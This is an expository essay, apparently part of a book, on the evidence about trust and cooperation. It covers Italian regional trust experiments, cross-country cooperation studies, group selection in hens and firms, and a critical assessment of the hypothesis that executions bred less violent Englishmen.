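In a large German survey, adult children of trusting parents were more trusting themselves, and their answers were closer to their mothers' than to their fathers'. Guiso and colleagues conclude from these data that parents teach their children more caution than they feel themselves. Their evidence is a negative constant in the regression, which means that when neither parent trusted people, the child probably didn't either. But the constant would also be negative if children simply copied their parents.

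Surveys from many countries fit the model better. Older people are more trusting than younger ones, as expected if experience corrects excessive caution. Trust also rises more steeply with age in countries where trust is high. However, the surveys compared people of different ages at about the same time, so the older generation may always have been more trusting.

Children don't always behave like their parents in experiments. In *Like Mother Like Son*, Cipriani, Giuliano and Jeanne had Hispanic and African American families play a public goods game and found no significant correlation between parents' and children's contributions. Guiso and colleagues suggest that the children, who were still in elementary school, were too young to have absorbed their parents' beliefs.

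### Preferences and beliefs in Italy

In 1958 the political scientist Edward Banfield blamed the poverty of a southern Italian village on "amoral familism", meaning that people cared only about their immediate families. If he was right, the South should have more selfish people. Bigoni, Bortolotti and colleagues tested this in *Amoral Familism, Social Capital, or Trust?* (2016), using games with 618 residents of four cities. The participants were chosen to match the Italian population in age, sex and employment, and everyone played with people from their own area.

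Northerners contributed 9.4 of 20 tokens to a common fund and southerners 8.2. In a trust game, northerners trusted 47.5 percent of the time and southerners 36.4 percent. But when participants simply divided money between themselves and others, about 26 percent were selfish in both regions. Differences in attitudes to risk didn't explain the gap in trust either.

Southerners' distrust may have been partly justified. Each truster dealt with two people at once. She kept 20 if she refused to trust. If she trusted, she got 36 when at least one of them repaid her and nothing when neither did. If one person in three repaid, trusting therefore earned the same on average as refusing. In the North, 34 percent repaid in Cuneo and 33 percent in Faenza. In the South, 32 percent repaid in Crotone and 25 percent in Ragusa. Trusting made almost no difference to average earnings in the first three cities,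 but it lost money in Ragusa. The overall difference in trustworthiness between North and South was not statistically significant.

In Aassve and colleagues' online trust game, participants didn't know where their partners lived. Southerners trusted as much as other Italians but returned less. They may therefore be wary of other southerners in particular, though that wariness doesn't explain why they returned less.

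*At the Root of the North-South Cooperation Gap in Italy* (Bigoni, Bortolotti and colleagues, 2019) reports two experiments designed to separate preferences from beliefs, using students in Bologna and Forlì who had grown up in different regions. In the first, 134 students said how much they would contribute for every possible average contribution by the rest of their group. Their expectations couldn't affect these answers, because each question stated what the others had contributed. About 70 percent of southerners and 62 percent of northerners were conditional cooperators, while 9 percent of southerners and 17 percent of northerners were free riders. Neither difference was statistically significant.

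In the second experiment, another 290 students guessed how much people in Cuneo, in the north, and Crotone, in the south, had contributed in the earlier study. They guessed 10.0 tokens for Cuneo and 8.9 for Crotone. Students from both regions expected about the same gap, so southerners were also pessimistic about other southerners.

Pessimism probably explains only part of the difference in contributions. In the first experiment, students gave about half a token more for each extra token others gave. If southerners expect 1.1 tokens less from their neighbours, they should give about 0.55 less, under half of the actual gap of 1.2 tokens. The gap should also shrink as people see what others give, because they change their own contributions by less than the difference they see. Beliefs can remain self-fulfilling indefinitely only if people match each other's contributions almost exactly, and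 only 7 percent of the students did so.

The second experiment also measured aversion to social risk, meaning the risk of being cheated by a person rather than losing by chance. Southerners demanded a 62 percent chance of a good outcome when a person would decide and 49 percent when a random draw would, a difference of 13 percentage points. Northerners demanded 61 percent when a person would decide, and their difference was only 3 points. Bigoni and colleagues suggest that southerners' greater aversion to social risk may help explain the cooperation gap, but the two regions did not differ significantly. The regions also differed mainly in how they treated the random draw, which can't explain why southerners trust people less.

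These southerners had all moved north to study, so they may not be typical. Casari and colleagues found no difference in conditional cooperation between Calabrian students who left for the Centre or North and those who stayed. But their die-roll experiment found more cheating in Calabria than in Emilia-Romagna, and students could not have cheated because they misjudged a partner, since the task had none. Southern and northern Italians may therefore differ in some kinds of honesty even if they are equally willing to cooperate with people who cooperate.

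### Cooperation in 125 countries

Low trust could be partly a mistake. *Homo cooperans* (2026), published in *Science*, reports an experiment with 101,123 people in 125 countries. About two thirds chose to cooperate, but people around the world underestimated how cooperative others were. Participants' choices depended on what they expected of others, what they thought people should do, and what they themselves preferred.

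*Global Evidence on Cooperation* (Andre, Boneva and colleagues, 2025), a companion paper, describes the experiment, which included more than 50,000 people. The researchers paired each participant with a stranger from the same country, and each could give up money to cooperate. If both did, the researchers donated to a climate charity. Overall, 69 percent of participants cooperated, but the share ranged from 28 to 92 percent across countries.

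Expectations matter in this game because someone who cooperates alone pays without producing a donation. A player who values the donation at twice what it costs her should cooperate only if she thinks at least half of others will. If 60 percent would cooperate but she expects 45 percent, she defects even though she would do better by cooperating. Telling her the true figure would change her decision, but it would not affect someone who doesn't care about the donation.

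People around the world underestimated each other, so their pessimism could help explain the differences between countries only if it were worse in the less cooperative ones. Even then, correcting it might not bring a country with 28 percent cooperators close to one with 92 percent.

Andre and colleagues also find that cooperation is higher where people trust strangers more and institutions work better, but any of the three could cause the others. Among migrants in the same country, those whose ancestors were more distantly related differed more in how much they cooperated. Families therefore seem to pass on something that affects cooperation, which could be values, beliefs or both.

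### Moving to a more trusting place

Researchers can study migrants to see how quickly beliefs change. According to Guiso and colleagues, the trust of second-generation Americans still reflects the country their ancestors came from, and this link takes about three generations to disappear. But emigrants may differ from the people they leave behind, so the best evidence comes from surveys of the same people before and after they move.

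In *Migration and Trust*, Marino Fages (2023) used such a survey to study people who moved between Swiss cantons, the country's largest administrative regions. Every year, respondents rated from 0 to 10 how much they thought most people could be trusted. He compared people who had already moved with similar people who would move later, so the result couldn't arise just because trusting people generally choose trusting places.

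Trust rose by 0.32 points among people who moved to a more trusting canton and fell by 0.22 points among those who moved to a less trusting one. These changes took about five years on average. The youngest migrants adapted most. Non-migrants showed no similar change, and migrants' trust in the federal government did not adapt in the same way.

The old and new cantons differed by an average of only 0.22 points in either direction, so people who moved to more trusting cantons seem to have changed by more than the whole difference. Judging by the reported significance level, the true increase could be from 0.02 to 0.62 points. The result is good evidence that adults' trust can change within a few years, but weak evidence about how much.

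The belief model allows for both this rapid change and the long persistence in the American data, though the two seem to conflict. Beliefs change when people deal with strangers and see what happens, and people in all the Swiss cantons probably do this often. But someone who arrives with so little trust that she avoids strangers may learn nothing. Distrust can also last for centuries in a place even if each newcomer adapts quickly, because they adapt to the distrust they find.

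### Telling beliefs from types

A survey that measures only trust can't show whether distrustful people have judged their neighbours correctly. The following observations would help to answer that question.

| What researchers could observe | If beliefs cause low trust | If selfish types cause it |
|---|---|---|
| How often people repay someone who has already trusted them | As often as elsewhere | Less often |
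| People's guesses about how many others are honest | Too low | Roughly right |
| Trust after people learn the true share | Rises | Stays low |
| Honesty of people who move to a trusting place | High from the start | Low at first, perhaps for life |

The second row is the least reliable, because conditional cooperators who expect others not to cooperate may hold back themselves, which can make the expectation true. Researchers then need to ask, as Bigoni and colleagues did, what people would do if they knew that others had cooperated.

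The remedy also depends on whether the problem is people's beliefs or the mix of types. If it is beliefs, people need a reason to try trusting each other once. In the investment example, a government could promise 0.5 to anyone who invested 1 and was cheated. Parents who believe that 50 percent of people are honest would then be just willing to let their children invest. If 80 percent of people are honest, the guarantee costs 0.10 per investment on average, and the government can withdraw it once people have learned that most others are honest. If only 10 percent are honest, it costs 0.45 per investment and investors still lose money, so they soon stop. In that case the remedy has to change the mix of types or protect people from cheats permanently.

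Even a successful guarantee might not be enough. Guiso and colleagues assume that the share of honest people never changes. But if people imitate whoever earns most, cheats will spread once trust returns, as they did in the one-shot trust game. In this example, the honest share would fall from 80 to 64 percent, the point at which investing stops being worthwhile. Before trust returned, distrust had protected the honest majority. A government that restores trust would therefore also need to ensure that honest people earn at least as much as cheats.

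## Hens in cages and firms in competition

Cheats can earn more than honest people in every town and still become rarer in the country as a whole if towns with few cheats grow much faster than towns with many. Biologists call this group selection and disagree about how often it happens in nature. Animal breeders have used it on purpose, and some economists think competition between firms works in a similar way and makes people more trusting.

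### Losing in each group but gaining overall

Suppose two groups have 100 members each, with 80 cooperators in one and 20 in the other. Everyone benefits from the cooperators in their group, so each member leaves 1 offspring plus twice the group's cooperator share. Cooperators leave 0.2 fewer because of what they give up.

| | Cooperator share now | Offspring per cooperator | Offspring per defector | Size of next generation | Cooperator share then |
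|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly cooperative group | 80% | 2.4 | 2.6 | 244 | 78.7% |
| Mostly selfish group | 20% | 1.2 | 1.4 | 136 | 17.6% |
| Both together | 50% | 2.16 | 1.64 | 380 | 56.8% |

Defectors do better than cooperators within each of the two groups, so the cooperators' share of each group falls. But four in five cooperators live in the group where everyone does well, while only one in five defectors do. Cooperators therefore leave more offspring on average than defectors, so their overall share rises.

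George Price, who co-wrote the Hawk–Dove paper, devised an equation that separates these two effects. For groups of equal size, let p_g be the cooperator share in a group, W_g the average number of offspring per member, and Δp_g the change in the group's cooperator share. Let W be the average number of offspring in the whole population. The change in the overall cooperator share is then

Δp = Cov(W_g, p_g)/W + E(W_g Δp_g)/W.

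The covariance, Cov, measures how strongly a group's cooperator share goes together with its number of offspring, and E is the average over groups.

In the example, the groups average 2.44 and 1.36 offspring per member, so the overall average, W, is 1.9. Each group's cooperator share differs from the average by 0.3, and its number of offspring per member differs from W by 0.54, so the covariance is 0.3 × 0.54, or 0.162. Dividing by W gives a gain of 8.5 percentage points from differences between the groups. Within the groups, W_g Δp_g is −0.032 in both, and dividing by W gives a loss of 1.7 points. The net gain is 6.8 points.

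The Price equation holds for any population, so it can't show by itself that group selection matters in a particular one. Whether it does depends on how much the groups differ. If the two groups had 55 and 45 cooperators instead of 80 and 20, the cooperators' overall share would fall from 50 to 47.6 percent. With these payoffs, that share rises only if the groups are further apart than about 66 and 34.

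The rule for individual sorting, ab > c, gives the same answer. The average cooperator here lives in a group that is 68 percent cooperative and the average defector in one that is 32 percent cooperative, so *a*, the difference, is 0.36. With b = 2 and c = 0.2, ab is 0.72, well above c.

### Why the gain fades

If the two groups stay separate, cooperators gain for only five generations. The last column of the table shows what happens if everyone's offspring instead form new groups each generation, with *a* still at 0.36.

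| Generation | Mostly cooperative group | Mostly selfish group | Both together | Both together, with regrouping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 20% | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 79% | 18% | 57% | 57% |
| 5 | 73% | 10% | 70% | 78% |
| 10 | 63% | 4% | 63% | 92% |
| 20 | 38% | 0.5% | 38% | 99% |

By the fifth generation, 96 percent of the population belongs to the mostly cooperative group. That group has hardly anyone left to outgrow, so the gain from differences between groups has shrunk from 8.5 points to 1.3. Cooperators still lose 1.7 points to defectors inside the group.

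Regrouping helps cooperators only if they tend to end up in the same groups, perhaps because siblings stay together or people choose their company. If groups of 100 were formed at random, they would all have nearly the same share of cooperators, and cooperators would decline from the start.

Replacing failed groups can also restore the differences between groups. Suppose the cooperative group splits after five generations, when 73 percent of its members cooperate, and sends out parties of four to settle empty land. By chance, about 28 percent of these parties will consist entirely of cooperators, who lose nothing to defectors until one arrives.

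### Breeding from the best cages

Hens that share a cage may peck each other to death, so farmers often trim their beaks. *Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages* (Muir, 1996) describes an experiment, begun in 1982, that tried to breed hens that could live together. Muir put each family of White Leghorns, the offspring of one father, in a shared cage, and then bred from the whole family or from none of it.

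| | Generation 2 | Generation 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Hens that died within a year | 68% | 8.8% |
| Average days survived | 169 | 348 |
| Eggs per 100 days of a hen's life | 52 | 68 |
| Eggs in a year per hen housed | 91 | 237 |

Most of the improvement in survival came by the third generation, while the rate of laying kept rising. Longer lives account for nearly two thirds of the increase in egg production, because a hen that lived 348 days but still laid at the old rate would produce about 181 eggs.

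Muir also kept unselected hens, one to a cage, and 9.1 percent of them died in the sixth generation. The selected hens therefore survived as well in shared cages as unselected hens did alone, and Muir concludes that their beaks may no longer need trimming. Because the unselected hens lived alone, we can't tell how many would have died in shared cages that year. Better conditions might explain part of the fall in deaths from 68 to 8.8 percent, but could hardly explain all of it.

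The hens may have become harder to hurt as well as gentler. Ellen, Rodenburg and colleagues (2014), in *The prospects of selection for social genetic effects to improve welfare*, note that deaths from cannibalism depend on the victim's genes as well as the attacker's. Choosing whole cages favours both traits.

### Why the best layers can make bad parents

Popular accounts often compare two ways of breeding hens. ProSocial World's *Truth and Reconciliation for Group Selection*, for example, describes Muir breeding one line from the best hen in each cage and another from all the hens in the best cages. But Muir's 1996 summary describes only the unselected hens and the line bred from whole families, so it doesn't show what happens when breeders choose the best individuals.

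Other evidence suggests that selecting hens individually can backfire. *The Impact of Early-Life Cecal Microbiota Transplantation on Social Stress* reports that more than 20 years of selection made a commercial strain, Dekalb XL, lay significantly more eggs, while deaths from aggression and related behaviour rose about tenfold among hens with untrimmed beaks. According to *Shifting the Level of Selection in Science*, the most productive hens in a coop are the ones that attack the others.

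Ellen and colleagues explain the problem by separating a hen's genetic effect on her own output from her effect on each of her cage-mates. In a cage of n hens, her total effect is

effect on herself + (n − 1) × effect on each cage-mate.

Suppose a bullying hen lays 20 more eggs than average but causes each of her 11 cage-mates to lay 3 fewer. Her total effect is 20 − 33, or −13, so a breeder who selects her for her own eggs lowers the flock's egg production. In a cage of five, her total effect would be 20 − 12, or +8. However, Ellen and colleagues think the harm a hen does to each cage-mate is usually smaller in a larger group.

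This has also happened with other animals, according to a review of earlier experiments. When a researcher selected individual flour beetles for larger populations, the next generation's population was smaller. Quail kept in groups of 16 unrelated birds and selected for their own weight became slightly lighter.

Choosing whole groups avoids this reversal, but it works well only if the members are related. If one bully lives with 11 unrelated hens, the cage's output falls by only 13 eggs, which a breeder could easily mistake for bad luck. If all 12 are bullies, each gains 20 eggs and loses 33 to the others, so the cage produces 156 fewer. *Multilevel Selection with Kin and Non-Kin Groups, Experimental Results with Japanese Quail* (Muir, Bijma and Schinckel, 2013) reports that selecting birds on both their own records and their group's increased body weight ten times as fast in groups of relatives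 as in random groups. Its estimates suggest that counting the group's record for a fifth of the total would be nearly as good as the best possible method.

The drawback is inbreeding, since choosing the best groups of relatives means breeding from few families. Breeders could instead watch the birds and reject those that peck. Ellen and colleagues cite an experiment in which this reduced pecking within three generations, but they consider the method too time-consuming for ordinary farms.

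### Banks, new firms and trust

Customers and lenders decide which firms survive. Francois, Fujiwara and van Ypersele, in *The Origins of Human Pro-Sociality*, argue that this competition between firms can make people more cooperative. A firm benefits when its employees help it even when this is against their own interest, such as by covering for a sick colleague. A firm full of shirkers may survive where competition is weak, but strong competition makes it more likely to lose business to firms whose employees help each other, and other firms may copy the more successful ones. Employees who get used to cooperation at work may come to expect it from strangers too.

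Surveys measured trust by asking whether people can generally be trusted or whether one can't be too careful. Among 614 American workers in 2004, those in more competitive industries were more trusting. Where the 50 largest firms' share of sales was 10 percentage points smaller, the share of workers who said that people could be trusted was about 2 points higher.

People with little working experience were no more trusting in competitive industries than elsewhere, but the difference in trust between industries grew with experience. This suggests that the link isn't simply due to trusting people preferring competitive industries. *Doux Commerces*, an earlier paper by van Ypersele and Francois, found a similar link between competition and trust in American data.

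Bank deregulation provides better evidence. American states once kept out banks from other states, and they lifted these rules at different times. After a state did so, credit became easier to get, and more firms opened and closed. Francois and colleagues compared 17,455 survey answers from 41 states between 1973 and 1994. Trust was not rising before deregulation and hardly changed for three years after it, but then began to rise. Their preferred estimate is a rise of 1.6 percentage points a year over the whole period after deregulation. In ProSocial World's *Does Competition Increase Trust?* (2021), the anthropologist Joseph Henrich puts the total gain at more than 12 points after about a decade.

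Deregulation also raised incomes, which could have made people more trusting. Francois and colleagues therefore looked at states with large oil reserves, where rising oil prices increased incomes without changing the banking rules. Trust didn't rise there. They also found no change in education, age or other characteristics that would explain the increase in trust after deregulation, so an influx of trusting people is probably not the cause.

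The effect is surprisingly large. If half of a state's adults worked in private firms and only they were affected, their trust would have to rise by 24 points to raise the state's average by 12. Either trust spread well beyond the workplace or deregulation also increased it in some other way.

### Germans who changed industry

A German survey asked the same people about trust in 2003, 2008 and 2013, so Francois and colleagues could compare individuals before and after they changed industry. The researchers measured competition as 1 minus the sum of the squared market shares. An industry with three equal firms scores 1 − 3 × (1/3)², or 0.67, and one with four equal firms scores 0.75.

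Moving from the industry with three firms to the one with four raised the chance that a person trusted others by about 4 percentage points. The margin of error is wide, from less than 1 point to nearly 7. People who moved to less competitive industries became less trusting on average, while those who stayed in the same industry barely changed. Those who moved to more competitive industries hadn't been growing more trusting before they moved, and their incomes didn't rise faster than other people's.

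These changes happened within the same people, so they can't come from trusting workers replacing distrustful ones. They resemble the changes among people who moved between Swiss cantons. If work in a competitive industry gave people a lasting cooperative disposition, their trust should not fall again so readily when they leave.

### A public goods game with rivals

Francois and colleagues also ran a laboratory experiment with 220 people in France. In each of 19 rounds, every participant had €10 and was paired with a new partner. Each euro either partner put into a shared fund paid €0.75 to each of them. In five of the eleven sessions, a pair received this payout only if it had contributed at least as much as a rival pair.

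Without rivals, the median contribution started at about €2 and fell below €1. With rivals, it started just under €5 and soon rose above €6. Afterwards, 67 percent of those who had faced rivals said that people could generally be trusted, compared with 51 percent of the others.

Experience during the game seems to have caused the difference. People who happened to meet generous partners contributed more and became more trusting. Generous rivals had the same effect on trust, even though they made it harder to win the money. So participants seem to have learned about people in general, rather than just feeling grateful to those who helped them. Francois and colleagues concede that it is hard to tell whether such a short experience has any permanent effect.

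### Incentives, learning or selection

The rivalry also changed what a purely selfish player should do. Without rivals, a player whose partner contributes €10 earns €17.50 by giving nothing and €15 by giving €10. If the pair competes against two rivals who also give €10 each, he still earns €15 by giving €10, but if he gives nothing, his pair loses its payment and he ends with only his own €10.

The psychologist Oliver Curry made this objection soon after the study came out, pointing out that almost every theory of cooperation predicts more cooperation when the rewards for it are greater (Darwinian Business, *Cultural group selection in the workplace*, 2018). Tim Waring, who supports cultural group selection, replied that groups can change quickly under selection because people learn their behaviour from each other. That is possible, but no pair in this experiment went out of business or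 multiplied, so the results don't show selection between groups. They show that people respond to incentives and to each other.

Other experiments confirm that rivalry between groups increases cooperation within them. *Between-group competition and human cooperation* found this even when players formed new groups in every round. The competition also raised average earnings, which punishment did not. In *Group-Level Selection Increases Cooperation in the Public Goods Game*, Eckel, Fatas and colleagues (2016) removed the lowest-earning groups from the game. Contributions were very high, but members of the surviving groups had reason to contribute just to avoid elimination, like the students who faced expulsion.

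Liu, Lin and Xin (2014), in *The Effects of Within- and Between-Group Competition on Trust and Trustworthiness*, had acquaintances play an investment game. Both kinds of competition made people more willing to trust, but competition within a group made them less trustworthy. A firm in a competitive industry might therefore lose the benefit of that competition if it makes its employees compete with each other for bonuses, much as a breeder does by choosing the best hen in each cage.

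### Hostility to outsiders

A group can outgrow its rivals by helping its own members or by harming the rivals. Suppose everyone in the mostly cooperative group gives up 0.1 offspring to attack the other group, and the attack halves that group's offspring. The attack raises cooperators' share of the next generation from 56.8 to 64.9 percent, but cuts the two groups' total offspring from 380 to 302. Selection between groups would favour the attack even though it harms the population as a whole.

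In the French experiment, trust in people in general rose, so competition doesn't always make people hostile to outsiders. But under the rules, rival pairs couldn't hurt each other, and both could win if they contributed the same amount. Rivals for territory or a single contract usually can't both win. Max Beilby, who writes Darwinian Business, warns that leaders can exploit outside threats to win support, even by starting a war.

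Increased trust in "people" may also be limited to certain groups. Someone who answers the survey question after years in a cooperative firm may be thinking of colleagues and customers, not foreigners or members of a rival community. Neither the American nor the German data can show whether this is so, because the question left "people" undefined.

### How strong is selection between human groups?

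Until the mid-1960s, biologists often explained behaviour by "the good of the group", suggesting, for example, that animals have fewer young when food is likely to run short. *Ronald Fisher and group selection* describes how George Williams's 1966 book and later work by Richard Dawkins and others replaced such explanations with ones based on genes. The main problem with group explanations, as in the two-group example, is that animals that don't hold back have more young than their neighbours. Restraint can therefore disappear from every group unless differences between groups are large enough to offset the loss.

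Supporters of group selection think human beings may be an exception. In *Selfish Genes Made Me Do It! (Part II)*, Turchin argues that people cooperate far beyond their relatives and the partners who can return a favour, so theories limited to those cases leave too much unexplained. Part of this dispute is about how to do the calculation, since the sorting rule and the Price equation gave the same answer in the example. The more important disagreement is about how much human groups differed and how often one replaced another.

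Migration reduces genetic differences between groups. If the two groups in the example exchanged 30 members at random before having offspring, they would have 62 and 38 cooperators, and cooperation would decline because the difference would be too small. Culture could keep the groups at 80 and 20 if newcomers adopted the customs of the group they joined, but they would have to adopt customs that involve sacrifice as readily as convenient ones.

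Even if groups stay different, they may replace each other too slowly to matter. Francois and colleagues cite an estimate by Soltis and others that a custom would take centuries to spread this way, based on how often tribal groups in Papua New Guinea died out. Firms fail much more often. If 8 percent of cooperative firms and 12 percent of uncooperative ones closed each year, and new firms copied the survivors, the cooperative share would rise from 50 to 62 percent in eleven years. That would be fast enough to produce a change within about a decade of deregulation. But Francois and colleagues measured how much workers trusted people. They did not measure how well workers cooperated at work or whether firms with more cooperative workers lasted longer.

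## Executions in late medieval Europe

Muir bred gentler hens by choosing which families could reproduce, and some scholars think European courts unintentionally did something similar to men by executing criminals. Charles Darwin raised the possibility in *The Descent of Man*. *Human domestication and the roles of human agency in human evolution* recounts his view that executing or imprisoning criminals kept them from freely passing on their bad qualities. The best-known modern version comes from the anthropologist Peter Frost and the population geneticist Henry Harpending, who argued in 2015 that executions could explain much of the fall in English homicide.

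A post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, *Politically Incorrect Paper of the Day* (2015), quotes Frost and Harpending's main figures. In 1500 England had 20 to 40 homicides a year per 100,000 people, and by 1750 it had 2 to 4. In each generation between those dates, courts executed 0.5 to 1 percent of all men, and about as many offenders died at the scene of the crime or in prison awaiting trial. Frost and Harpending assume that these men were the most violent 1 to 2 percent and left no children.

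Earlier courts executed far fewer people. According to Brewminate's *The power of the criminal corpse in the medieval world*, only six of 178 lawsuits from the tenth and eleventh centuries mention capital punishment, and most criminals, including murderers, paid fines. Hanging was rare again by 1856. *Coroner's Inquests* reports that inquests in England and Wales that year led to 109 convictions for murder or manslaughter but only 16 hangings. The hypothesis therefore applies to a few centuries at most.

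### The breeder's equation

Animal breeders predict the effect of selection with a short formula,

R = h² × S.

The selection differential, S, is the average of a trait among those who become parents minus the average in their whole generation. Heritability, h², is the share of the variation in the trait that comes from genetic differences. The response, R, is how much the average changes in the next generation. If a breeder chooses hens and cocks from families that lay 10 more eggs than average, and heritability is 0.3, their daughters should lay 3 more than average.

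For violence, suppose that men's propensities follow a bell curve, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The most violent 1 percent then average 2.67. If a share d of men die and their average propensity is m, the average among the rest falls by

dm / (1 − d).

The most violent 1 percent average 2.67 standard deviations above the mean, so removing them lowers the mean by 0.01 × 2.67/0.99, or 0.027 standard deviations. The top 2 percent average 2.42 above the mean, and removing them lowers it by 0.049. With a heritability of one half, the next generation is less violent by only 0.013 to 0.025 standard deviations.

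In his lecture slides *Quantitative Genetics*, Harpending estimates how far the average propensity for violence must have fallen to explain the drop in England's yearly homicide rate from 50 to 0.5 per 100,000 over 800 years. He assumes that everyone above a fixed threshold of violence kills. If the share of killers fell from 50 to 0.5 in 10,000, the average propensity must have fallen by 1.3 standard deviations. These shares are ten times the yearly homicide rates, which is reasonable because more people kill in a lifetime than in any one year. Using the yearly rates themselves would give a fall of 1.1 standard deviations.

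A fall of 1.3 over 32 generations is about 0.04 per generation, which requires a selection differential of 0.08. Frost and Harpending conclude that executions supplied at most a little over half of this (0.049, or 61 percent).

However, children inherit from both parents, and courts executed few women. If selection acts only on fathers, the response is half as large. The table shows the effect of twenty generations of executions, or about five centuries, starting from 50 homicides per 100,000.

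| Most violent men killed in each generation | Fall in propensity if selection acts equally on women | Homicide rate then | Fall if it acts only on men | Homicide rate then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.27 | 22 | 0.13 | 34 |
| 2% | 0.49 | 11 | 0.25 | 24 |

At Harpending's rate of 0.04 per generation, the fall over this period should be 0.8, which would leave a homicide rate below 4 per 100,000. Executions of men alone would produce between a sixth and a third of that fall.

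Executions explain even less of the change between 1500 and 1750, when they were at their height. A tenfold fall in homicide requires a shift of about 0.7 standard deviations in only ten generations, and executing men would produce a shift of only 0.07 to 0.12 over that time.

### Whom the courts killed

These calculations also assume that courts identified the most violent men. Frost's *In the wrong place at the wrong time?* (2015), a reply to critics, examines a 1735 book of the life stories of 198 executed criminals. Only 34 were executed for murder, while 111 were executed for robbery and 37 for theft. Frost argues that many of the robbers had also killed. Most murders went unsolved, so juries looked at a man's character and record for signs of worse crimes. Dick Turpin, for example, had committed murder but was hanged for stealing horses.

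Frost concedes that the executed men probably weren't exactly the most violent 1 to 2 percent. He thinks most came from the most violent 16 percent, and disproportionately from the extreme end of that group. If courts had picked 2 percent of men at random from that 16 percent, the executed men's average propensity for violence would have been 1.5 instead of 2.4, and the selection differential would fall from 0.049 to 0.031. If courts had picked from the most violent third, the differential would be 0.022. The book is also called *Lives of the Most Remarkable Criminals*, so its subjects may have been worse than the typical executed thief.

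Courts also punished people for being poor or for defying their superiors. The historian Barbara Hanawalt found that fourteenth-century English juries acquitted people accused of murder even more readily than those accused of theft, because villagers accepted fighting as a way to settle quarrels. Prominent people were often prosecuted for homicide but seldom hanged. A wife who killed her husband, or a servant who killed her master, was guilty of "petty treason", which the law treated as worse than murder. History of Parliament's *The barbarity of the medieval criminal law* (2020) describes a 13-year-old servant burned in 1338 for murdering her mistress.

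Frost points out that the model also errs in the other direction by assuming that each person the courts executed would otherwise have killed only once. Some robbers killed repeatedly, and one gang member confessed to more than sixty murders. But executing such a man prevents his future murders whether or not violence is heritable, so executions could have lowered homicide immediately without making the next generation any less violent.

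### Children of the condemned

The Marginal Revolution post objects that criminals may have had children before their execution. Frost's *How many were already fathers* (2015) replies with figures from the same book. Only 32 of the 198, or 16 percent, had known children, and 40 percent had ever married. More than half died before 30, at a time when Englishmen first married at 27 on average.

The book doesn't give the number of children for nine of the parents. If they had two or three children each, the whole group had about 0.4 children per person. In a stable population, men average about two children who survive to adulthood. Even if all the criminals' known children had survived, they would have weakened the selection by only about a fifth, though some men probably had children they didn't know about or acknowledge.

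We can combine these corrections. Suppose courts killed 2 percent of men, picked at random from the most violent 16 percent, and these men had a fifth as many children as others. With selection only on fathers, the shift over twenty generations is

20 × 0.5 × 0.031 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.12 standard deviations,

or about 15 percent of the 0.8 that the fall in homicide would require.

Frost himself raises what may be a better objection, that many of these criminals might have had few children even if they had lived, so executing them changed little. He thinks violent men had once left many children as leaders of warrior bands, but lost their chances of marriage as society turned against them. Selection against violence would then have been self-amplifying, with each violent man having fewer children as violence became rarer. In the Hawk–Dove game, by contrast, aggression succeeds most when it is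 rare, so the remaining Hawks become more common again once the killing stops. Frost's figures come from a single period, so they can't show which pattern applied.

### Explanations that need no genetic change

Frost and Harpending's figure for heritability comes from modern studies, in which genetic differences account for about half of the variation in aggression. Heritability depends on how much people's surroundings differ, so it may have been lower when some men grew up amid feuds and others in quiet towns. At a heritability of 0.2, the shift of 0.12 would fall to 0.05. Twin studies may also overestimate heritability. *On the big list of causes* (2023) notes that estimates of genetic influence on behaviour fell when researchers began to measure DNA directly.

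Harpending's model also assumes that the threshold for killing stayed constant. If it had risen by 0.8 standard deviations while people's dispositions stayed the same, homicide would have fallen just as much. Courts could have raised the threshold by offering another way to settle disputes, and so could the fear of hanging. Frost agrees that policing, schools, churches and public disapproval drove the decline, but thinks they also gradually changed the gene pool.

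One way to separate deterrence from inheritance is to see what happens when punishment stops. In the expulsion experiments, contributions fell once nobody could be expelled. Frost notes that English homicide has risen only modestly since controls on violence loosened in the last half-century, which he would expect if dispositions had changed. But people still face police and prisons, and grow up among others who disapprove of violence.

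Homicide rates can also change much faster than a gene pool. *Persistently high impact of alcohol use on fatal violence in Lithuania* reports that the country's homicide rate fell from 8.7 to 2.2 per 100,000 between 2004 and 2019. By Harpending's method, this is a shift of nearly 0.4 standard deviations, which would take about thirty generations to produce by executing the most violent 2 percent of men. In Finland, the rate exceeded 60 in 1918, just after a civil war, and was 1.11 in 2017, according to *Forensic psychiatry in Finland*. Selection can't have caused most of either fall, though slower changes in England could still be partly genetic.

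Researchers have proposed several social causes. The historian Randolph Roth, whose book *American Homicide* is discussed in *There is no society, just homicidal individuals*, emphasises whether people consider their government legitimate and identify with their fellow citizens. *US homicide rates increase when resources are scarce and unequally distributed* argues that people take more violent risks when they compete for scarce resources. Neither explanation is specific to English homicide between 1500 and 1750, but both show how the same people could become more or less violent.

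Supporters of the genetic account might point instead to how long regional differences in violence last. *Migration and the persistence of violence* (Larsen, Lenz and Mikkelborg, 2025) studied millions of migrants within the United States and found that people who moved from historically dangerous areas to safer ones kept much of their original risk of becoming victims of violence. Larsen and his colleagues suggest that migrants carry learned behaviour or culture with them. But migrants also carry their genes, so the study doesn't settle the question. A person's risk of becoming a victim is also only an indirect sign of their own aggression.

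Genetic histories like this one can also attract people who want to rank populations. Pharos (2020) criticises Frost's related writing on skin colour and describes its appeal to white supremacists. *Echoes of the Past* attacks the science writer Nicholas Wade for treating differences between societies on different continents as genetic. Wade based this view partly on a similar argument about England between 1200 and 1800. Frost and Harpending's calculation concerns change within one country, so even if it were right, it would not be evidence for such comparisons between populations.

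### Ancient DNA

DNA from old graves could test the hypothesis directly. In January 2024 Frost proposed checking medieval and later remains for changes in a few genes that earlier studies had linked to male violence.

In a much larger survey, *Ancient DNA reveals pervasive directional selection across West Eurasia*, Akbari, Perry and colleagues (2026) analysed DNA from 15,836 ancient people from Europe and the Near East. They found that combinations of gene variants now associated with higher intelligence-test scores, income and years of schooling became more common over the last ten thousand years. These trends disappeared only when they left out between 449 and 1,056 regions of the genome. If aggression is similar, changes in a handful of genes would reveal little about it.

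Most of the selection behind those trends took place more than 2,000 years ago, well before the executions. Akbari and colleagues do not discuss aggression, and their method is designed to detect steady change over thousands of years, so it could easily miss a shift lasting ten or twenty generations. They also warn that variants associated with a trait today may have had different effects in the past.

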